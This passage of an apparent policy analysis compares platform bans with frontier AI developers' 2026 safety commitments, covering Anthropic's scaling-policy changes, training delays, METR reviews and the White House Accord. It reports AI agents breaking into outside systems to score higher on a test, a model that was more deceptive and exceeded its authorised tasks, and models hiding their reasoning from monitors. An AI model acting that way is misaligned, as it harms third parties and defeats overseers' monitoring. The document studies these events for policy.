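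The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% | 100% (14 companies) |
| Reporting what models can and cannot do | 64% | 100% (Anthropic) |
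| Researching risks to society | 55% | 100% (Google) |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% | 100% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | 100% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Using AI on large social problems | 35% | 67% (six companies) |
| Paying outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI) |
| Guarding model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI) |

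The paper gives two averages for guarding model weights because it scores the data company Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The best score in that row excludes Palantir. Guarding model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, whichever Palantir score is used.

The 92% for marking AI-made content is misleading, because companies that made no images or audio got full marks automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Without the four indicators on marking content, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 47%.

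Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 published what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested their models for every danger the commitments listed, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Cost can't fully explain the results, because eight companies scored zero on the promise to reward people who report flaws, which a large company can easily afford.

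The overall average understates how well frontier developers did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of those ten hardly train models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. Forum membership was itself one of the 30 indicators, but it accounts for only about three percentage points of the gap.

### What the scores leave out

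Only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its model weights well but kept its methods secret would have scored zero. It might have had good reason, since a full description of its defences could help a thief.

The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of abuse.

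No one checked whether the companies' documents were true, either. By this method, X would have earned a point in 2024 for its written rule against nonconsensual nudity, even though it ignored every report in the Michigan audit.

The study also has no baseline. A company that met 15 of the 30 indicators before it signed and 16 afterwards would score 53%, even though signing had raised its score by only three points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign scored higher because their existing practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show what they changed because of it.

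The scores describe a single date, so it would take a second round of scoring to find out whether the companies have done more or less to keep their commitments since 2024. Donald Trump's administration rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel those commitments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The dated versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are better evidence of how long safety promises last. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up with what those models could do.

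Anthropic's policy assigned each level of model ability a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because models that would need them were still several generations away. The promise was therefore vaguest for the models most likely to trigger a pause.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic says its policy encouraged them to do so.

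| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced the safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Required tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause; added public goals and risk reports |
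| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several ways it had fallen short of the policy in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

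Anthropic disclosed a three-day delay that outsiders would probably never have learned about otherwise, which counts in its favour. But it also responded by relaxing its rules, doubling the time allowed between tests. It said in the new policy that it could not yet confidently predict the safety margin.

In May 2025, Anthropic similarly changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. Anthropic called the change minor. A critic could reasonably answer that the company weakened the standard just when it had to comply.

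The policy led to a real restriction on Anthropic's product. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it could do this alone and at a reasonable cost.

### Why Anthropic removed the promise

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was rewriting the policy because the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.

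Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. It said governments had instead moved slowly and had begun to give more weight to competitiveness and growth. California, New York and the EU did begin requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success. But no law required competitors to pause if Anthropic did, and the company saw little benefit in pausing alone.

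Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report in which RAND called protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new safety goals are not binding, but the company must grade its own progress towards them. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and outside experts review them in certain circumstances.

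Within six weeks, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, and the other was to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both were easy to check but also fairly easy to achieve. Anthropic replaced the research goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

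Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, and its own explanation partly supports them. The company wrote that it had recognised in 2023 that it probably could not meet some of the later standards alone. Competition and the absence of a law therefore did not come as a surprise, and they were the conditions under which a promise to pause would have mattered most.

Anthropic also benefited from its reputation for caution. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If some of them joined because of the promise to pause, Anthropic kept that benefit after withdrawing the promise.

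The defence is that the promise would have had no useful effect if only one company kept it. If Anthropic had stopped while its competitors carried on, the world would still have had equally powerful models, from developers that might take less care. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers likewise wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On this view, regular risk reports and outside reviews are worth more than a promise that the company would abandon when it was required to stop.

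If-then promises of this kind are also hard to violate outright. Anthropic changed its policy publicly, gave its reasons and kept the old versions online. It never announced that a model had triggered a pause and then trained a bigger one anyway. X, by contrast, left its rule on intimate images in place and ignored it.

The critics still have the stronger argument about the promise's value. A company that can cancel a restriction when it becomes burdensome has told the public its intentions without binding itself. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this gives the public nothing extra, because any company can do that without a policy.

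The defence also depends on whether the replacements work. If outside reviewers can find problems and get the company to fix them, the public may have gained from the change.

### Models held back in 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down during 2026, although no published promise clearly required it. OpenAI first paused after a security breach. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into outside companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

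In September, OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and that it could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

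This was costlier than most of the platforms' bans, because OpenAI gave up its own product after paying to train it. But it soon launched a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI may therefore have been applying a standard closer to "no worse than the last model" than to a fixed level of safety.

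Anthropic delayed a model at an earlier stage, before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was willing to extend it.

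Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to alignment and related projects. It had paused launches of new frontier models too. It promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

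Anthropic did all this less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when a delay might have worried investors. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He could point to the delay as evidence that he meant what he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could catch up.

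### How much time the delays bought

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week delay in training and estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is small because Anthropic paused only the pretraining run. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the later run can use what they learn. Losing two or three days out of 42 is like working at 93% to 95% of normal speed for six weeks.

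The 14-day waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept to it, because it applies again to each new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

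| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses that the range of possible results is wide. The comparison between the measures is more reliable than any single number. It suggests that a modest rule matters more than a dramatic pause if the company keeps following the rule. However, Anthropic's waiting period is only an experiment, so the company could end it at any time.

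Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car. Amodei rejects stopping as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

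These estimates measure only time, but Anthropic said it delayed mainly to improve security and alignment. If the company used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than three days, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether it did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, had raised this problem in September after earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that companies should use the extra time to add serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

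### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The risk reports introduced with version 3.0 give outsiders claims to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. It based this on eight claims, including that the models had little ability to act covertly, that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

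METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, published its review of this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

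METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered. Its agreement therefore offers little reassurance about later, more capable models.

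Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report. METR read them for its review and publicly concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But METR could not use Anthropic's report to find anything Anthropic had missed. Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed that July show why this matters. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

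Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of such tests. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January, in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic found the gap because it needed to show records to an outsider, and a review of its written report would probably have missed it.

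METR has since obtained better access. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, a step encouraged by the White House Accord of September 2026. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

METR used extensive non-public data for a second review in November, this time of the report's section on automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from this review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had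 done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

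## Comparison: which platform pressures reach frontier AI developers

Six METR employees can now see much of what Anthropic does internally. Its customers, card networks and app stores see little beyond its products, and it is hard to press a company about something you can't see. A frontier developer's conduct has three parts:

- Outputs: what its products give users, such as a picture or a piece of code.
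- Releases: which models it lets outsiders use, and when.
- Internal work: which models it trains, and how it uses them before release or without ever releasing them.

The platforms' bans on intimate images are most like rules on AI outputs. But some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 came from internal work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes several of them, including the break-in at Hugging Face, to unreleased models. A stricter rule on releases would not have prevented that break-in.

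A developer that holds back a model can still use it to build the next one, so limiting releases may move the danger into the company's internal work, much as bans moved users to other sites. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The table rates how much each pressure has made frontier developers more careful. "Strong" means at least one developer changed course soon after the pressure began and the link is fairly clear. "Some" means the link is doubtful or the change was small. "Opposite" means the pressure mostly pushes developers to be less careful.

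| Pressure | Outputs | Releases | Internal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Strong | Some | Some, after incidents |
| Business customers | Some | Opposite | Opposite |
| Card networks | None known | None known | None known |
| App stores | Strong | None known | None known |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | None known | Opposite | Opposite |
| Insurers | None known | None known | None known |
| Staff | None known | Some | Some |
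| Governments | Strong, sometimes opposite | Some | Some |

### Reputation and investors

Reputational pressure affects outputs most, because anyone can share a chatbot's embarrassing answer. Google switched off Gemini's image generator over pictures that were embarrassing but legal, and OpenAI tightened Sora after a famous actor complained. xAI resisted pressure over Grok for longer, so this pressure works better on some developers than on others.

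The evidence that such pressure affects releases is weaker. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, when another failure would have been hard to excuse. But OpenAI's own tests had found the problems, and it might have held the model back without that pressure. In its internal work, OpenAI paused training in July only after its agent had attacked other companies, and those attacks would have been hard to keep quiet.

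Investors seem hard to alarm. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

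Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot force it to hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. This protects Anthropic from one pressure against restraint, but it also leaves very few people to decide how fast to move. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

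### Business customers in place of advertisers

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company has no plan to sell advertising. So advertisers, who made Google act within a day in 2017, have no advertising to withdraw from Anthropic.

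Frontier AI developers' business customers have different concerns from YouTube's advertisers. The advertisers worried about which videos their brands appeared beside, whereas a bank that uses Claude to write software worries about whether the software works and what it costs. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes growing concern about cost and mentions a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%.

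Customers also care about their own data. Mowshowitz lists the data retention rules for Anthropic's model Fable among the reasons for a weak third quarter. These complaints put some pressure on outputs by giving developers a reason to make products reliable and discreet, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Safety incidents don't seem to have driven many customers away. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in July 2026, but its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. It lost ground to OpenAI and others, but OpenAI had an incident at least as notorious that summer. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground mainly because of the quality of its models compared with its competitors'.

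Customers push developers to release new models and to do the training this requires. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). If the company stopped releasing models, most of its income would soon depend on products that competitors had overtaken.

Developers can also release a model to selected customers, which falls between full release and none. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had offered its model Mythos only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and had just added another 150 organisations. A limited release still earns money, so it is easier for a company to accept than a pause.

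### Card networks and app stores

Card networks' rules cover more than illegal content. When payment processors pressed Steam over lawful games, they cited a Mastercard rule that also covers damage to Mastercard's brand. But the known disputes all concerned what a merchant sold or displayed, not how a company trained or tested its product.

Card networks also have less leverage over a developer that sells to businesses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, so a large customer can probably pay for them as part of its cloud bill. If all of Anthropic's business customers paid by other means and all its other customers paid by card, losing card payments would have cost it about $3.4 billion in the third quarter, or a fifth of its revenue. Anthropic would have survived losing card payments more easily than Pornhub or Civitai could. A developer that relied more on individual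 subscribers would lose a larger share of its revenue.

The networks took no public action against X over Grok's sexual images of real people, so they seem unlikely to drop a developer over a disputed test of a model's abilities.

Apple got a frontier developer to change its product when it rejected an update to the Grok app and warned that it could remove the app. But Apple reviews apps, and the models behind them usually run on computers the developer owns or rents. A developer can often replace an app's model without submitting a new version, and can sell the same model on the web or to businesses. Apple therefore has little influence over model releases and none over training.

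### Cloud companies, chip makers and insurers

Cloud companies rent out the computers that developers use to train and run their models. If one cut off a developer, training would stop within hours, and few other companies could replace that much capacity. Cloud companies and chip makers therefore have more power over a developer's internal work than card networks had over Pornhub's uploads.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have a strong reason not to use it, because they earn money when Anthropic trains larger models and again when they resell those models. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes the three companies at least $269 billion for computing, which is four years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

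The debt also pushes Anthropic to keep growing, because a developer that paused for a year would still have to pay for the computers. A supplier is unlikely to leave a customer worth tens of billions of dollars. MrDeepfakes apparently closed when a service provider left it, but a provider could easily do without such a notorious site.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, signed a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026 alongside the developers that buy Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia did not make sales conditional on safety.

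The nuclear industry's mutual insurer helped make American nuclear power safer by working closely with the inspectors at INPO. An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, but it must be able to estimate the risk and pay the claim. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

Another problem with relying on financial losses is that a developer can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $2 trillion. Even if a court held the developer liable for all the damage, the developer could pay only a fifth. L in the inequality would be $2 trillion for the company and $10 trillion for everyone, so the company would spend too little on prevention. Insurers might still have some influence over smaller harms, such as data breaches,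 but no insurer is known to have made a frontier developer change its conduct.

### Staff

Employees can see internal work that customers and suppliers cannot. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

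Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared they would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed a model's pretraining to improve security.

Anthropic had already told Mills about a delay when Mills's article appeared, so the article probably did not cause it, although Amodei announced the delay publicly six days later, on 30 November. Employees and Amodei himself may have argued for it earlier in private.

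Staff have power because they can leave for a competitor, which is a serious threat when so few people can do the work, and because they can tell reporters or regulators what they know. In 2015, Reddit's employees helped decide on its ban at a company-wide meeting. At xAI, by contrast, the tiny safety team evidently did not stop Grok's Spicy Mode.

But employees often own shares, and many joined because they wanted to build powerful AI. At Anthropic they also receive a class of shares that lets them vote only on certain matters. The New York Times report about OpenAI suggests that executives can ignore internal warnings for months. So staff pressure deserves a rating of only "some" for releases and internal work.

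### Governments: subpoenas, reviews and a proposed ban

Law had its clearest effect on model outputs, as when xAI restricted some of Grok's images only where they were illegal. Governments have begun to regulate more than outputs.

The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and has since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency confirmed this in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios first reported the subpoenas in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relays that report, each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to make executives testify.

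The agency is looking for violations of consumer protection law, which forbids companies from deceiving their customers. A developer that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use could face a penalty, even though no law required the safeguard. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government review frontier models before their release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. According to the consultant Craig McDonogh, cited by PPC Land, Trump put off signing that draft after people in the industry objected, and the final order allowed 30 days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all welcomed it. Pre-emption theory would predict this of an industry that can soften a rule but not stop it, although the known objections came partly from investors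 and not from the developers themselves.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As Reason magazine reported in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Casar has since said that one of his priorities for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

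The bill would restrict internal work directly, which no American law on platforms did. Its effect on developers so far is hard to estimate. A company has little reason to spend billions heading off a bill that looks unlikely to pass, but the narrower version could worry developers more because it targets the work that some of them have based their plans on.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

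1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor assesses the controls from outside.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

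The original text had no dates. After a meeting with the companies in December, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
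| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which made no one responsible for checking compliance. An outsider will be able to tell in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company could meet every December deadline without changing any of its models.

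The Accord covers training as well as products, so on paper it applies to internal work. It also came within about three months of the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the chemical industry took several years after Bhopal to adopt Responsible Care. The companies probably moved quickly in part because they had to give up so little. Anthropic and OpenAI already tested their models extensively, and Anthropic was already working with METR.

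### Governments pressing in both directions

The cryptography case of December 2026 is the closest AI developers have come to a fast voluntary takedown in their internal work. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

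On 5 December the two competitors said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Like four platforms responding to the British home secretary in 2017, they quickly made the easier concession. Those platforms promised a forum but did not change their encryption.

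In February 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales to other defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

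Anthropic could afford to lose its contract, worth up to $200 million, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. The wider damage was harder to predict, and in October the company still listed its conflict with the administration among the risks to investors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

In the week the dispute peaked, Anthropic kept two limits on how customers could use its product, despite threats from its own government, but dropped its promise to pause training, partly because its competitors had no such limit. The limits on use affected a small share of its sales, while a pause could have affected nearly all of them.

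Officials almost always pressed platforms to remove more content, but a frontier developer may have to defend its restrictions against a government that is also a customer. More government pressure may therefore not lead to more restraint.

### How early people notice the harm, and who suffers it

Motherboard found the deepfakes forum while it was small, and five companies banned the videos about two months later. People complained about Grok within days. Even the developer may be slow to notice problems in internal work. Anthropic did not discover a January 2026 break-in by one of its models until August. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

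The incidents of 2026 were limited and led to new rules. Mascellino connects the Accord's wording on hacking with disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. If smaller failures usually come before serious ones, companies may have time to react. Nobody knows whether smaller failures will come first, and such a warning is least likely from a model that can deceive its monitors.

The platforms also faced pressure from identifiable victims. Holly Jacobs could meet legislators and describe what had happened to her. AI products have such victims too, including Bryan Cranston and the women in Grok's pictures. The victims of the 2026 break-ins were mostly organisations, which attract less sympathy than individuals do. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims who can testify, so employees and researchers have to argue from test results and forecasts.

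### What restraint costs

Reddit's ban affected a small part of its site, whereas holding back a model affects what a developer sells. If a six-week delay in releasing a model cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose about $775 million at the third quarter's rate. That is more than 15,000 times the $50,000 a year we supposed for Reddit.

Internal work may matter even more to the business. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, which the company says it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow this work much unless the whole industry does. A promise to limit it would therefore restrict the company's main plan.

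Rules on outputs usually cost a developer much less than a pause. A developer that stops its chatbot from undressing people in images loses some users but can still sell it to everyone else. xAI's limits on Grok and Anthropic's filters on biological weapons content are both rules of this kind. Both cost more than Reddit's ban but far less than a pause.

### Correcting mistakes and checking compliance

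A platform can delete an image, though copies may survive elsewhere. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. OpenAI could have done this if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra and found the same problems later. But a developer can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded or stolen. After Civitai deleted its models of real people, thousands of them soon appeared on Hugging Face.

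Deleting a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. If an agent has broken into a hospital's computers, removing the agent doesn't restore the records. If a model has helped researchers find a faster way to train its successor, they will still know the method after they delete the model. Prevention is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for most platform content, and a rule that depends on complaints is much less useful.

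Outsiders can test outputs fairly easily. Reuters and Ofcom both tested Grok, and the Michigan researchers audited X with a handful of accounts, a method that would not have worked for auditing a training run.

Outsiders such as METR depend on a developer to grant them access to its internal work. Even the government's own reviews may be hard to follow. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for overseeing frontier AI, arguing that Congress needed it to write a law.

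### The case that the analogy holds

Someone who believes platforms are a good guide to how developers will behave can point out that developers have already made larger sacrifices than most platforms did. OpenAI gave up a finished model, and Anthropic delayed a training run soon after its stock market listing. Neither company had lost its card payments or faced a law that clearly required these steps. Pornhub deleted its library only after the card networks stopped processing its payments.

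Frontier developers are also few and share a reputation, so they should find it easier to agree than chemical companies did. Their leaders increasingly ask for common limits. Altman praised a proposal for industry-wide limits from OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

Frontier AI developers also have suppliers that could pressure them. Three cloud companies have leverage over Anthropic similar to what Visa and Mastercard had over Pornhub, even if they don't want to use it. The card networks were also reluctant to act in 2020. A law or scandal that made the cloud companies responsible for what their customers trained could quickly change their minds.

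### The case that it fails

The developers' restraint in 2026 was expensive but brief. OpenAI had a replacement on sale within two months, and forecasters put the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at a few days. A platform's ban could also work without other platforms joining it. When Reddit banned intimate images, victims had one less site to worry about, whatever 4chan did. But if one developer stops training while others continue, the most dangerous model may arrive at almost the same time as it would have otherwise.

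The difference in suppliers is a bigger problem for the comparison. Pornhub's purge is the best example of a company accepting a rule that badly hurt its business, and it depended on suppliers that would lose little by leaving. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose hundreds of billions of dollars in expected payments if they dropped frontier AI developers. Google also trains its own frontier models, so a safety condition from Google could look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

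The analogy is strongest for outputs, where the harm is visible, victims can complain and outsiders can test the product. It is weakest for internal work, where all five differences make voluntary rules harder to start or check. Releases fall in between, since the public can see when a company launches a model but not what its tests found beforehand.

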